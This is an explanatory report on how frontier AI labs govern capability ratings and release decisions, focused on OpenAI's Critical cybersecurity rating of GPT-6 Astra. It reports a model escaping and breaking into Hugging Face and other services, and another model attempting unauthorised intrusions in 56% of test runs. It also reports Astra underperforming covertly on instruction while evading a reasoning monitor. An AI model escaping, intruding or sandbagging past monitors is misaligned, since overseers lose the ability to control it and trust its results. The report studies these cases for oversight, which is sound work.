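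On 30 November, 20 days after the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). When Anthropic meets the threshold, Version 3.4 requires a pause only in the two situations involving competitors, though the company may pause whenever it chooses. That version was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

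### Whether the change weakened the policy

Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. When AI reaches that point, version 3.4 instead requires Anthropic to work through its list of projects and report on them. The November ruling would not have triggered the version 2.2 requirement immediately, because it was about expected models, but it would have given Anthropic a deadline for security measures it had not yet specified.

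Anthropic could answer that this duty was partly an illusion, because nobody had written the ASL-4 standard and the company could have written an easy one. Version 2.2 also let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a dangerous competitor, but only if it could point to an actual one. Version 3 builds the same concern into the ordinary rules, although Anthropic said the situation had not yet arisen. A company that cannot meet a standard can also stop until it can, but Anthropic gave up its commitment to do so.

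Anthropic's critics also object to the work itself. After the November filing, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself (Techkoll, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) answered this kind of criticism by arguing that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that a leading company can draw its rivals towards safer practices. He also argued that the field must slow down, and proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. His position is consistent with version 3, in which Anthropic asks for industry-wide rules that it will not adopt alone.

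The Risk Reports improve on the numbered levels, under which a model either needed the next set of safeguards or did not, so a rise in risk from "very low" to "low" would not have registered. Anthropic now has to publish such changes, along with failures like the missing classifiers and some information about models it never releases. But it has not said how high the risk would have to be before it stopped. It paused general releases voluntarily in November, and the policy sets no condition for resuming them.

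## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still required the company to halt development when a model reached the Critical threshold, until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Anthropic had dropped a similar rule six months earlier. Astra was the first model to which OpenAI's rule applied, and the company released it two days after confirming its Critical rating. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it announced a rewrite only after it suspected that Astra had already reached that level.

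### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI applied the 15 April 2025 version of its framework to Astra. That version reduced the number of capability levels to two (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). High covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers abilities that could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table gives the thresholds for two of the three areas.

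| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
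| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A hardened system is one that its makers have deliberately secured against attack.

For self-improvement, OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of one generation and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024. The faster pace must last "several months". If that means three, OpenAI would build about three new generations before it met this condition. The company calls the condition a lagging indicator and treats a superhuman research agent as the leading one.

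OpenAI's requirements for High models depend on the area. A model that is High in self-improvement needs only tighter security. A model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against its own misaligned actions before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. OpenAI wrote an appendix with examples of safeguards and security controls for High models, but no equivalent for Critical ones.

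### From test scores to a recommendation

For each automated test, OpenAI sets a warning score in advance, which it calls an "indicative threshold". Astra's biology results, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), show how much judgement is still needed after a model reaches this threshold. Four tests cover the skills that OpenAI thinks a novice would lack, mainly troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI set the threshold for three of them at the 80th percentile of human experts.

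| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra exceeded the threshold on three tests if its refusals count as correct answers, and on two if they do not. OpenAI counts them as correct because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still know the answer. It also suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution, but said that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

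Once the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has such results, it can decide that the model has reached the capability level, rule that out, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by experts or a laboratory trial. OpenAI describes ruling the level out only for models that score below the indicative thresholds. It does not say what happens when a model exceeds a threshold on an automated test but a deep dive then suggests that it is harmless. The SAG could presumably still rule the level out, since the framework also calls for holistic judgement.

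The SAG bases its second assessment on a Safeguards Report, in which staff describe how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which mildly discourages it from asking for long delays.

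### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI set out the chain of authority in Appendix B of the framework. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot overrule anyone or delay a decision by withholding its advice. OpenAI wrote that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so leadership can decide without its participation. Only the board can overturn leadership's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand reports.

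Suppose the SAG finds the safeguards on a new model inadequate and recommends four more weeks of testing. The chief executive could still release the model the next day. The board could reverse that decision, but Appendix B does not require leadership to tell the SSC about the disagreement before the release. It also gives the SAG no formal way to appeal to the board. SAG members could still raise a concern like any other employee. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, though OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive parts.

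Changes to the framework follow the same process, in which the SAG reviews a proposal and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The people who decide whether a model is Critical can therefore also change the definition of Critical or the consequences of that rating, unless the board intervenes.

### The earlier High ratings

OpenAI had already used the framework to prepare for High ratings before it had firm evidence. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. That July, it began treating its leading models as High in biology as a precaution. It did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and that release led to a dispute over California's AI law.

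In its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, dated 9 July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both areas. It ruled out Critical in cybersecurity because, it said, the two strongest models, Sol and Terra, could find flaws and build parts of attacks but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target without help.

Precaution had caused fairly little disruption in these cases, because OpenAI could prepare the safeguards for a High rating while it kept developing the model.

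### Astra from suspicion to release

The Astra case followed the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models also broke into four other services. Astra was not involved. According to the chief scientist's account in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated its abilities. Soon after this misjudgment, the company had to rate Astra, a stronger model.

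On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. It said government agencies and selected safety organisations would also test the model. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

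On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to "evolve" the framework but gave no date. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the rewrite was already under way.

OpenAI also described a new monitoring system that day. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It required the system for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models "of Sol capability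 or higher". This was in effect a new capability level, defined by comparison with an existing model, that does not appear in the framework.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, 25 days after it first raised the possibility. It announced at the same time that the safeguards were good enough for release.

**3 September.** OpenAI released Astra and published the system card.

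### Which pauses came from the rating

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer, and only some of them because of Astra's possible rating.

| Work | When it stopped | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | The incident | OpenAI checked each kind of work and let it resume under new controls |
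| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release, including some training for Astra | For two weeks after the incident | To secure the training systems | Smaller-scale work resumed first |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security controls | From 7 August | The possible Critical rating | A "significant number" of workloads were still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | OpenAI was holding it back on 18 August | To set higher safety requirements and gather more evidence of alignment | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |

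The reasons partly overlapped. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI blamed the slowdown on both the incident and Astra. The same day, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On 1 September, OpenAI linked the two-week pause only to the incident.

The two-week pause is weak evidence that a Critical rating stops development, because OpenAI would probably have paused without the rating. The restrictions of 7 August are better evidence because they applied specifically to Astra, and OpenAI imposed them the day after it concluded that the model might be Critical.

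### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI had retired the tests it used for the High rating in cybersecurity because models had become too good at them. It used harder tests for Astra and hired Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, to run a separate set of Irregular's own. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

| Test | What it measures | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
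|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploiting flaws in software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

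These results show a large improvement, but none of them corresponds directly to the Critical threshold. OpenAI's system card gives an indicative threshold for Critical in biology but not in cybersecurity. The perfect score on ExploitBench is particularly hard to interpret. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by exploiting a different, already public flaw that it recalled.

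The expert-led tests matched the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal and some standard tools and asked it to compromise a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The specialists supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that this version lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also succeeded against the hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers.

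Irregular's findings were less clear-cut. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI gave Astra web access and let up to 64 copies work together, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The two companies may also define "fully hardened" differently.

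Compared with the threshold's text, the published evidence is strong on autonomy and weaker on breadth. The first condition requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI described complete attacks on one browser and one operating system. The second condition requires novel attack strategies developed from a high-level goal, which the expert tests partly covered. OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra had met. Its public summary resembles the first but is worded more loosely, referring to "well-protected systems" instead of hardened critical ones and omitting severity.

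A strict reader could have argued that Astra merited only a High rating. But OpenAI may have withheld stronger evidence for security reasons, and the higher rating was sensible for a model that could break into a current browser by itself. The higher rating had also become easier to give. It would have meant a halt on 7 August, but by 1 September OpenAI had built the safeguards and considered them sufficient.

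### The thresholds Astra did not reach

OpenAI found that Astra did not reach the Critical level in biology or the High level in self-improvement. For biology, it used four tests of biological design, three of them new, and retired two older ones. In one of the retired tests, early versions of the model could infer how many answers were correct from the name of a setting in the test software.

Astra fell below the indicative threshold on all four tests. It came closest on a test of predicting how well altered viral shells assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI called the thresholds preliminary. For the three new tests, it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts and acknowledged that setting thresholds was difficult. OpenAI therefore ruled Astra out partly on the basis of tests and thresholds it was still revising.

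For self-improvement, OpenAI tested whether Astra could solve 41 real problems from its own research experiments that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%), which was below the company's threshold for a High rating. Three days after the release, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. This is compatible with the test result because the High threshold describes a mid-career engineer. A High rating in self-improvement would have changed little, since it would have required security controls that Astra already needed for its other ratings.

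Deliberate underperformance could explain these negative findings but not the Critical rating, because it can only make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming test, the monitor caught none. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

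Astra was following instructions in these tests, and OpenAI did not report that it had underperformed without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, such as solving much harder mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. The institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors. The results make low scores less reassuring than they were for earlier models, though they do not show that the ratings in biology and self-improvement are wrong.

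### Who approved the release

Before release, OpenAI had to consider both that people might use Astra for attacks and that Astra might attack something without authorisation. On a set of jailbreaks designed to get help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten such prompts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore added other defences, including classifiers that can block an answer and restrictions on who may use the most advanced hacking abilities. Four private organisations tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and took steps to block them.

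OpenAI tested for unauthorised attacks under conditions similar to those of the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model was reliable in other settings.

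The Safety Advisory Group recommended the release and OpenAI's leadership approved it, both based on an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI published a summary of the report. The company did not say whether Altman or a designee made the decision, and it mentioned no role for the Safety and Security Committee or the board. The framework did not require approval from either, even for the first model rated Critical.

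The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind such reports, in July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed.

### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

Journalists mostly described the slowdown as OpenAI following its framework. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's development as the framework required, and contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. Forlini wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. The framework's text supports a halt, but whether OpenAI carried one out depends on when the rule took effect and what could end it.

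On 7 August OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. In biology and cybersecurity, it had handled the same kind of doubt about the High threshold by treating the model as if it had crossed it. If it had done the same here, the rule would have required it to halt all development of Astra until it had specified a Critical standard. Instead, it paused only the work that did not meet its new controls.

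OpenAI could answer that the new controls were the Critical standard. The rule requires a halt only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI published a list of measures on the day it raised the possibility of a Critical rating, so work that complied with them could continue. This reading is reasonable, but the list was short and general. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had defined stronger security requirements over the weeks since the Hugging Face incident, but gave no date. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a Critical standard existed on 7 August or whether OpenAI developed Astra for a time without one.

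The halt rule also never applied to a model with a confirmed Critical rating, because OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and confirmed the rating four days later, when it already considered its safeguards adequate. A company can always avoid a halt this way by postponing the formal finding until its safeguards are ready. There is no sign that OpenAI delayed the finding for that reason, and it announced its suspicion promptly. But the framework sets no deadline for ruling on a suspicion.

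In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any of its models reached Critical. When it confirmed Astra's rating, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version, and it applied the same thresholds in the system card two days later. It published no revised framework between the announcement of 18 August and the release 16 days later. This did not break a commitment, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation. The framework also allows the release of a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, but the company had to decide what "sufficient" meant for Astra without a published standard for models at that level.

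Rewriting the rules in a hurry might have been worse, because leadership would have been changing them while deciding whether Astra satisfied them. Anthropic did something similar when it narrowed its definition of insider threats eight days before announcing its ASL-3 protections. Because OpenAI left the text unchanged, outsiders could at least compare its conduct with a rule it had written 16 months earlier.

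*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not state how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI described its safeguards for Astra in detail, including encryption of the model's weights, monitoring that alerts staff, and alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use. But it likewise did not state what result would have been bad enough to prevent the release.

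OpenAI's own account was more favourable. On 7 August it said the framework had already helped guide it through earlier transitions, and on 18 August it described the slowdown as a deliberate choice to pace development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the field needed tools "for coordinating this sort of pacing across labs and across countries". The slowdown was real and costly, and the framework gave OpenAI a reason to announce it, but OpenAI still decided how long the delay would last.

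OpenAI gave lower ratings to its next two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it released on 22 September. It treated both as High in biology and cybersecurity and protected them with the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes OpenAI's safeguards by stage, from isolated test environments during research to monitoring after release.

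The halt rule may next matter in biology, where OpenAI has started preparing before any model reaches Critical. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, is developing four scenarios of how an expert might misuse a model, and has expanded its list of possible safeguards. If OpenAI turns that list into a written standard before it has a model to rate, it will be easier to tell whether the model meets the standard.

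## Who decides at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft also determine the capability levels of their own models, but they are less open than Anthropic and OpenAI about who makes the decision. Meta gives the titles of two officers, and Microsoft refers to a group of executives. Google and xAI do not name a decision-maker in their frameworks. Google does publish findings on successive Gemini models, which show how it has treated models close to a threshold.

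### Five facts about each framework

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version. xAI (2026), which makes the Grok models, put its current framework into effect on 30 June. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February.

| | Google | Meta | xAI | Microsoft |
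|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | 2, 8 April 2026 | Unnumbered, 30 June 2026 | Unnumbered, February 2026 |
| Who assembles the evidence | Unnamed staff, with inside and outside experts "as needed" | Staff from several disciplines, under the Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named | Unnamed staff, who send executives a recommendation |
| Who rules | No decider named, only "the appropriate governance function" | The Chief AI Officer and the Director set the risk level, and at least one of them approves release | No decider named | Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
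| Who can overrule | Not stated | Not stated, though the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director | Not stated | Not stated |
| Is a board told | No mention of a board | General board oversight, with no duty to report each ruling | No mention of a board | General board oversight, with no duty to report each ruling |
| What is published | No promise to publish rulings | A report on each major release, with the risk level and the reasons for it | No promise to publish; results "will be documented" | Relevant evaluations and the model's risk classification |

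Google listed a description of its internal governance among the additions in version 3.1. The three-sentence description mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures", but it mentions no officer or committee.

### The bodies that review a Gemini model

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) identifies the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal Google DeepMind body, as the group that "made release decisions". The council commented on early safety assessments and later reviewed results from evaluators outside the team that built the model. Those evaluators kept their test questions from the developers, who therefore could not tune the model to pass.

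Google (2026) has since described a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases". This forum may be the framework's "appropriate governance function", but the framework does not link the two.

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), cybersecurity experts reviewed the test results to determine whether the model had reached the critical level. Specialists may therefore decide what the model can do, while a committee decides whether to release it. If so, the committee relies heavily on the technical judgement of people Google does not name.

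### Critical levels, alerts and tracked levels

Google's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels. A model at one of these levels could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. There are five:

- **Weapons:** the model gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add expected harm "at severe scale".
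- **Cyberattacks:** it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to do the same.
- **Manipulation:** it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google calls this level exploratory.
- **Research acceleration:** Google or others have used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates.
- **Research automation:** it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

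Google gives no figure for "severe" or "substantially" in the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both put numbers on comparable terms.

Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level, using test results, expert opinion or other information. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment, but an alert does not mean that Google has found the dangerous capability.

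Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the gap between the alert and the critical level a "safety buffer". While a model stays below the alert, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. Once a model passes the alert, Google can no longer assume this and has to examine the model more closely.

When a model triggers an alert, Google estimates how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually adds safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

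A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a written argument that Google has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The unnamed governance function must accept that argument before Google releases the model. For the two research levels, it must also accept the argument before Google uses the model internally for high-risk work, such as automating AI research.

Unlike OpenAI, Google has no rule that halts development when a model reaches a critical level. When assessing misuse, Google may also consider that a competitor's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, which would lower the marginal risk of its own model. Google treats this argument as an ordinary consideration, while Anthropic requires a special vote when it relies heavily on it.

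In April 2026 Google added two tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One concerns weapons. The other concerns human control, and a model reaches it if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining that control.

### Gemini rulings from August 2025 to February 2026

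| Model | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert reached; critical level undecided at release and later ruled out | Alert reached; critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Alert not reached, under a new definition | Alert reached; critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Alert not reached | Alert reached; critical level not reached |

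Google released Deep Think without deciding whether it had reached the critical level for weapons. At the time, a model reached that level if it could significantly help someone with few resources carry out scientific procedures, and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. Google found that Deep Think had enough knowledge to help at some stages of some routes to harm. Instead of recording whether the model had reached the level, as it normally would, Google wrote that the model needed more evaluation.

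Google added safeguards before releasing Deep Think, including monitoring for misuse and limits on abusive accounts, and supported them with an internal safety case. Its designation of the model was precautionary, much like the one Anthropic had made for Claude Opus 4 ten weeks earlier. By November, Google had a formal label for such cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (Critical Capability Level), and reported that further analysis had ruled out the level for Deep Think.

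Google had changed the definition in the meantime. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. The weapons level now depended on how much expected harm a model would add in particular scenarios. Under this definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold that Deep Think had passed.

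Gemini 3 Pro does not seem less capable than Deep Think in biology. It did notably better on multiple-choice questions about cloning and about as well on questions about virology experiments. The new definition and methods probably explain much of the change in rating. Google argued that the new approach was better calibrated to real-world harm, and its other evidence supports a low rating. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model mostly found that it saved time, and outside testers found that it sometimes hindered people with little training.

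Harm is a better basis for safeguards than knowledge alone, but it is harder for outsiders to check, and Google called its own estimates of harm "highly uncertain". The lower rating had little immediate effect because Google kept safeguards as a precaution.

Google's cybersecurity ruling on Gemini 3 Pro shows how an alert differs from a critical level. Google gave the model 12 hard tasks, each testing one difficult step in an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. It counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It used unintended shortcuts on two of them, but Google counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them without the shortcuts. This result put the model above the alert.

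Google had expected these tasks to become too easy, and had commissioned 13 harder ones that simulate complete attacks. In a typical sequence, the model must find a weakness, exploit it, explore the network and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. Google concluded from these preliminary results that the model was below the critical level.

Gemini 3 Pro's failure on the harder tasks is good evidence that it could not carry out such attacks alone. But Google's critical level concerns help to attackers, and a skilled person might connect steps that the model could only perform separately. To estimate the value of such help, Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage cost and how much of it AI could automate. It did not say how large a saving would bring a model to the critical level, so readers cannot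 tell how far Gemini 3 Pro was from it.

Google gave even less evidence for its next cybersecurity ruling. In February 2026 it found Gemini 3.1 Pro more capable in this area than Gemini 3 Pro, but still below the critical level. The model card includes no cybersecurity scores, so it does not show how much closer the new model came to that level.

In the same card, Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks where the human reference solution scores 1, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Google still placed the model below the alert for automated research but did not give the score that would trigger the alert. That finding may well be right, since a few tasks lasting hours cover little of what a research team does, but readers cannot confirm it from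 the model's score alone.

In October, Google published a much fuller account of its next generation, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It assesses the critical and tracked levels for weapons separately, and considers whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. Two weeks after Google's safety announcement for Argon, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) introduced a stronger model with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. Google's models had first passed the cybersecurity alert more than a year earlier.

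### Two officers at Meta

Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk decide together whether to rate a model's risk before safeguards as "critical," "high," or "moderate or lower." The risk is rated high if releasing the model could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has described. In one scenario, an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take human experts a month or more to find.

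Meta can rate a model critical if its release would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk under its release plan. The rating therefore partly depends on whether safeguards would work, although Meta describes it as a measure of risk before safeguards. Two models with the same abilities could receive different ratings if Meta had better safeguards for one of them.

Meta is also inconsistent about who approves a release. In one passage, either the Director or the Chief AI Officer may approve it, but in another, the Chief AI Officer must. The difference would matter if the Director wanted to release a model and the Chief AI Officer did not.

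Meta promises to publish more than the other three companies. Its preparedness reports should include the risk level, the evidence for it, the internal process that led to release and, where possible, the reasons for any redactions. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the first report under the new framework, on Meta's model Muse Spark. According to AllMind's summary of that post, Meta found no evidence that Muse Spark had autonomous abilities that would risk loss of control. Loss of control is one of the framework's three areas of risk, along with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

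### An unnamed decider at xAI

xAI makes acceptable risk a condition of releasing a model to the public. It bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", but does not say whose judgement this is. It assigns "risk owners" to deal with particular risks and watch for incidents, without giving them authority over releases.

The thresholds have also become less specific. xAI (2025) said its previous framework, dated 31 December, set out "quantitative thresholds". The June 2026 version refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no numbers or definitions for them.

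xAI does publish test results. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), released in April under the previous framework, covers weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and describes the methods and results for each. For a model released under the June framework, a reader could not tell from similar results whether it had crossed a threshold. The release would show only that somebody at xAI had found the risk acceptable.

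### Microsoft's executives and their delegates

Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with general tests of skills such as reasoning and software engineering. Models that do well get a deeper assessment, which rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. A model rates high in autonomy, for example, if it can complete a range of general tasks that would each take a person several days, and critical if it can automate all of AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

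Staff then send the executives a recommendation, in which staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release the model securely. The executives also check that staff made a good-faith attempt to discover everything the model can do. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and release until it can.

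Microsoft lists manipulation and loss of control among the capabilities it tracks but has not yet set levels for either, so its executives have no written standard for judging them. Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification, but its framework does not include one for any model.

### Officers, boards and public findings

When a company names an officer to decide, employees and regulators know whom to ask for reasons, but one person's mistake may be enough to release a dangerous model. A committee can bring in more expertise and disagreement, but outsiders can't judge whether it does unless they know who its members are and whether one of them can block a release. Google's framework specifies neither. Microsoft lets its executives delegate the decision, which weakens the advantage of making them responsible because the public may not know who the delegate is.

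None of the four frameworks gives the board a vote on a ruling or requires anyone to inform it before a release. Anthropic always informs its board and sometimes needs its approval. A board can stop a release by withholding a required approval, but a board that is only informed must intervene on its own initiative. Directors at Meta and Microsoft have general oversight powers, but under these frameworks they might not learn of a doubtful ruling until after the model is released.

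Outsiders can notice when a company changes its standards if it publishes its findings. Google published its weapons ruling for both Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, so readers could see that the alert had disappeared and ask whether the model or the definition had changed. xAI could make a similar change under its June framework, and outsiders would be unable to tell.

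## The boards and trusts that oversee the deciders

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who rule on a model's capabilities answer to bodies that are supposed to put the company's mission first. OpenAI has the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which is part of its nonprofit's board, and Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Both have substantial formal powers, but they can act only on problems they know about, and there is no public case of either blocking or delaying a release or changing a rating.

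| Body | Information it receives | Timing | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Reports it asks for; its chair also gets what the for-profit company's directors get | No set time before a release | Any release, even one the Preparedness Framework allows |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | No set report on each ruling | No set time before a release | It can reverse the executives' decision, and can replace the for-profit company's directors |
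| Anthropic's board | The ruling on each Risk Report | After the two officers rule | It oversees the chief executive, and its approval is compulsory when marginal risk plays a major role |
| Anthropic's LTBT | The same ruling, and advance notice of some major corporate actions | After the ruling; before the corporate actions | It can withhold approval in marginal-risk cases, and otherwise acts through the directors it elects |

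### What OpenAI's earlier directors were not told

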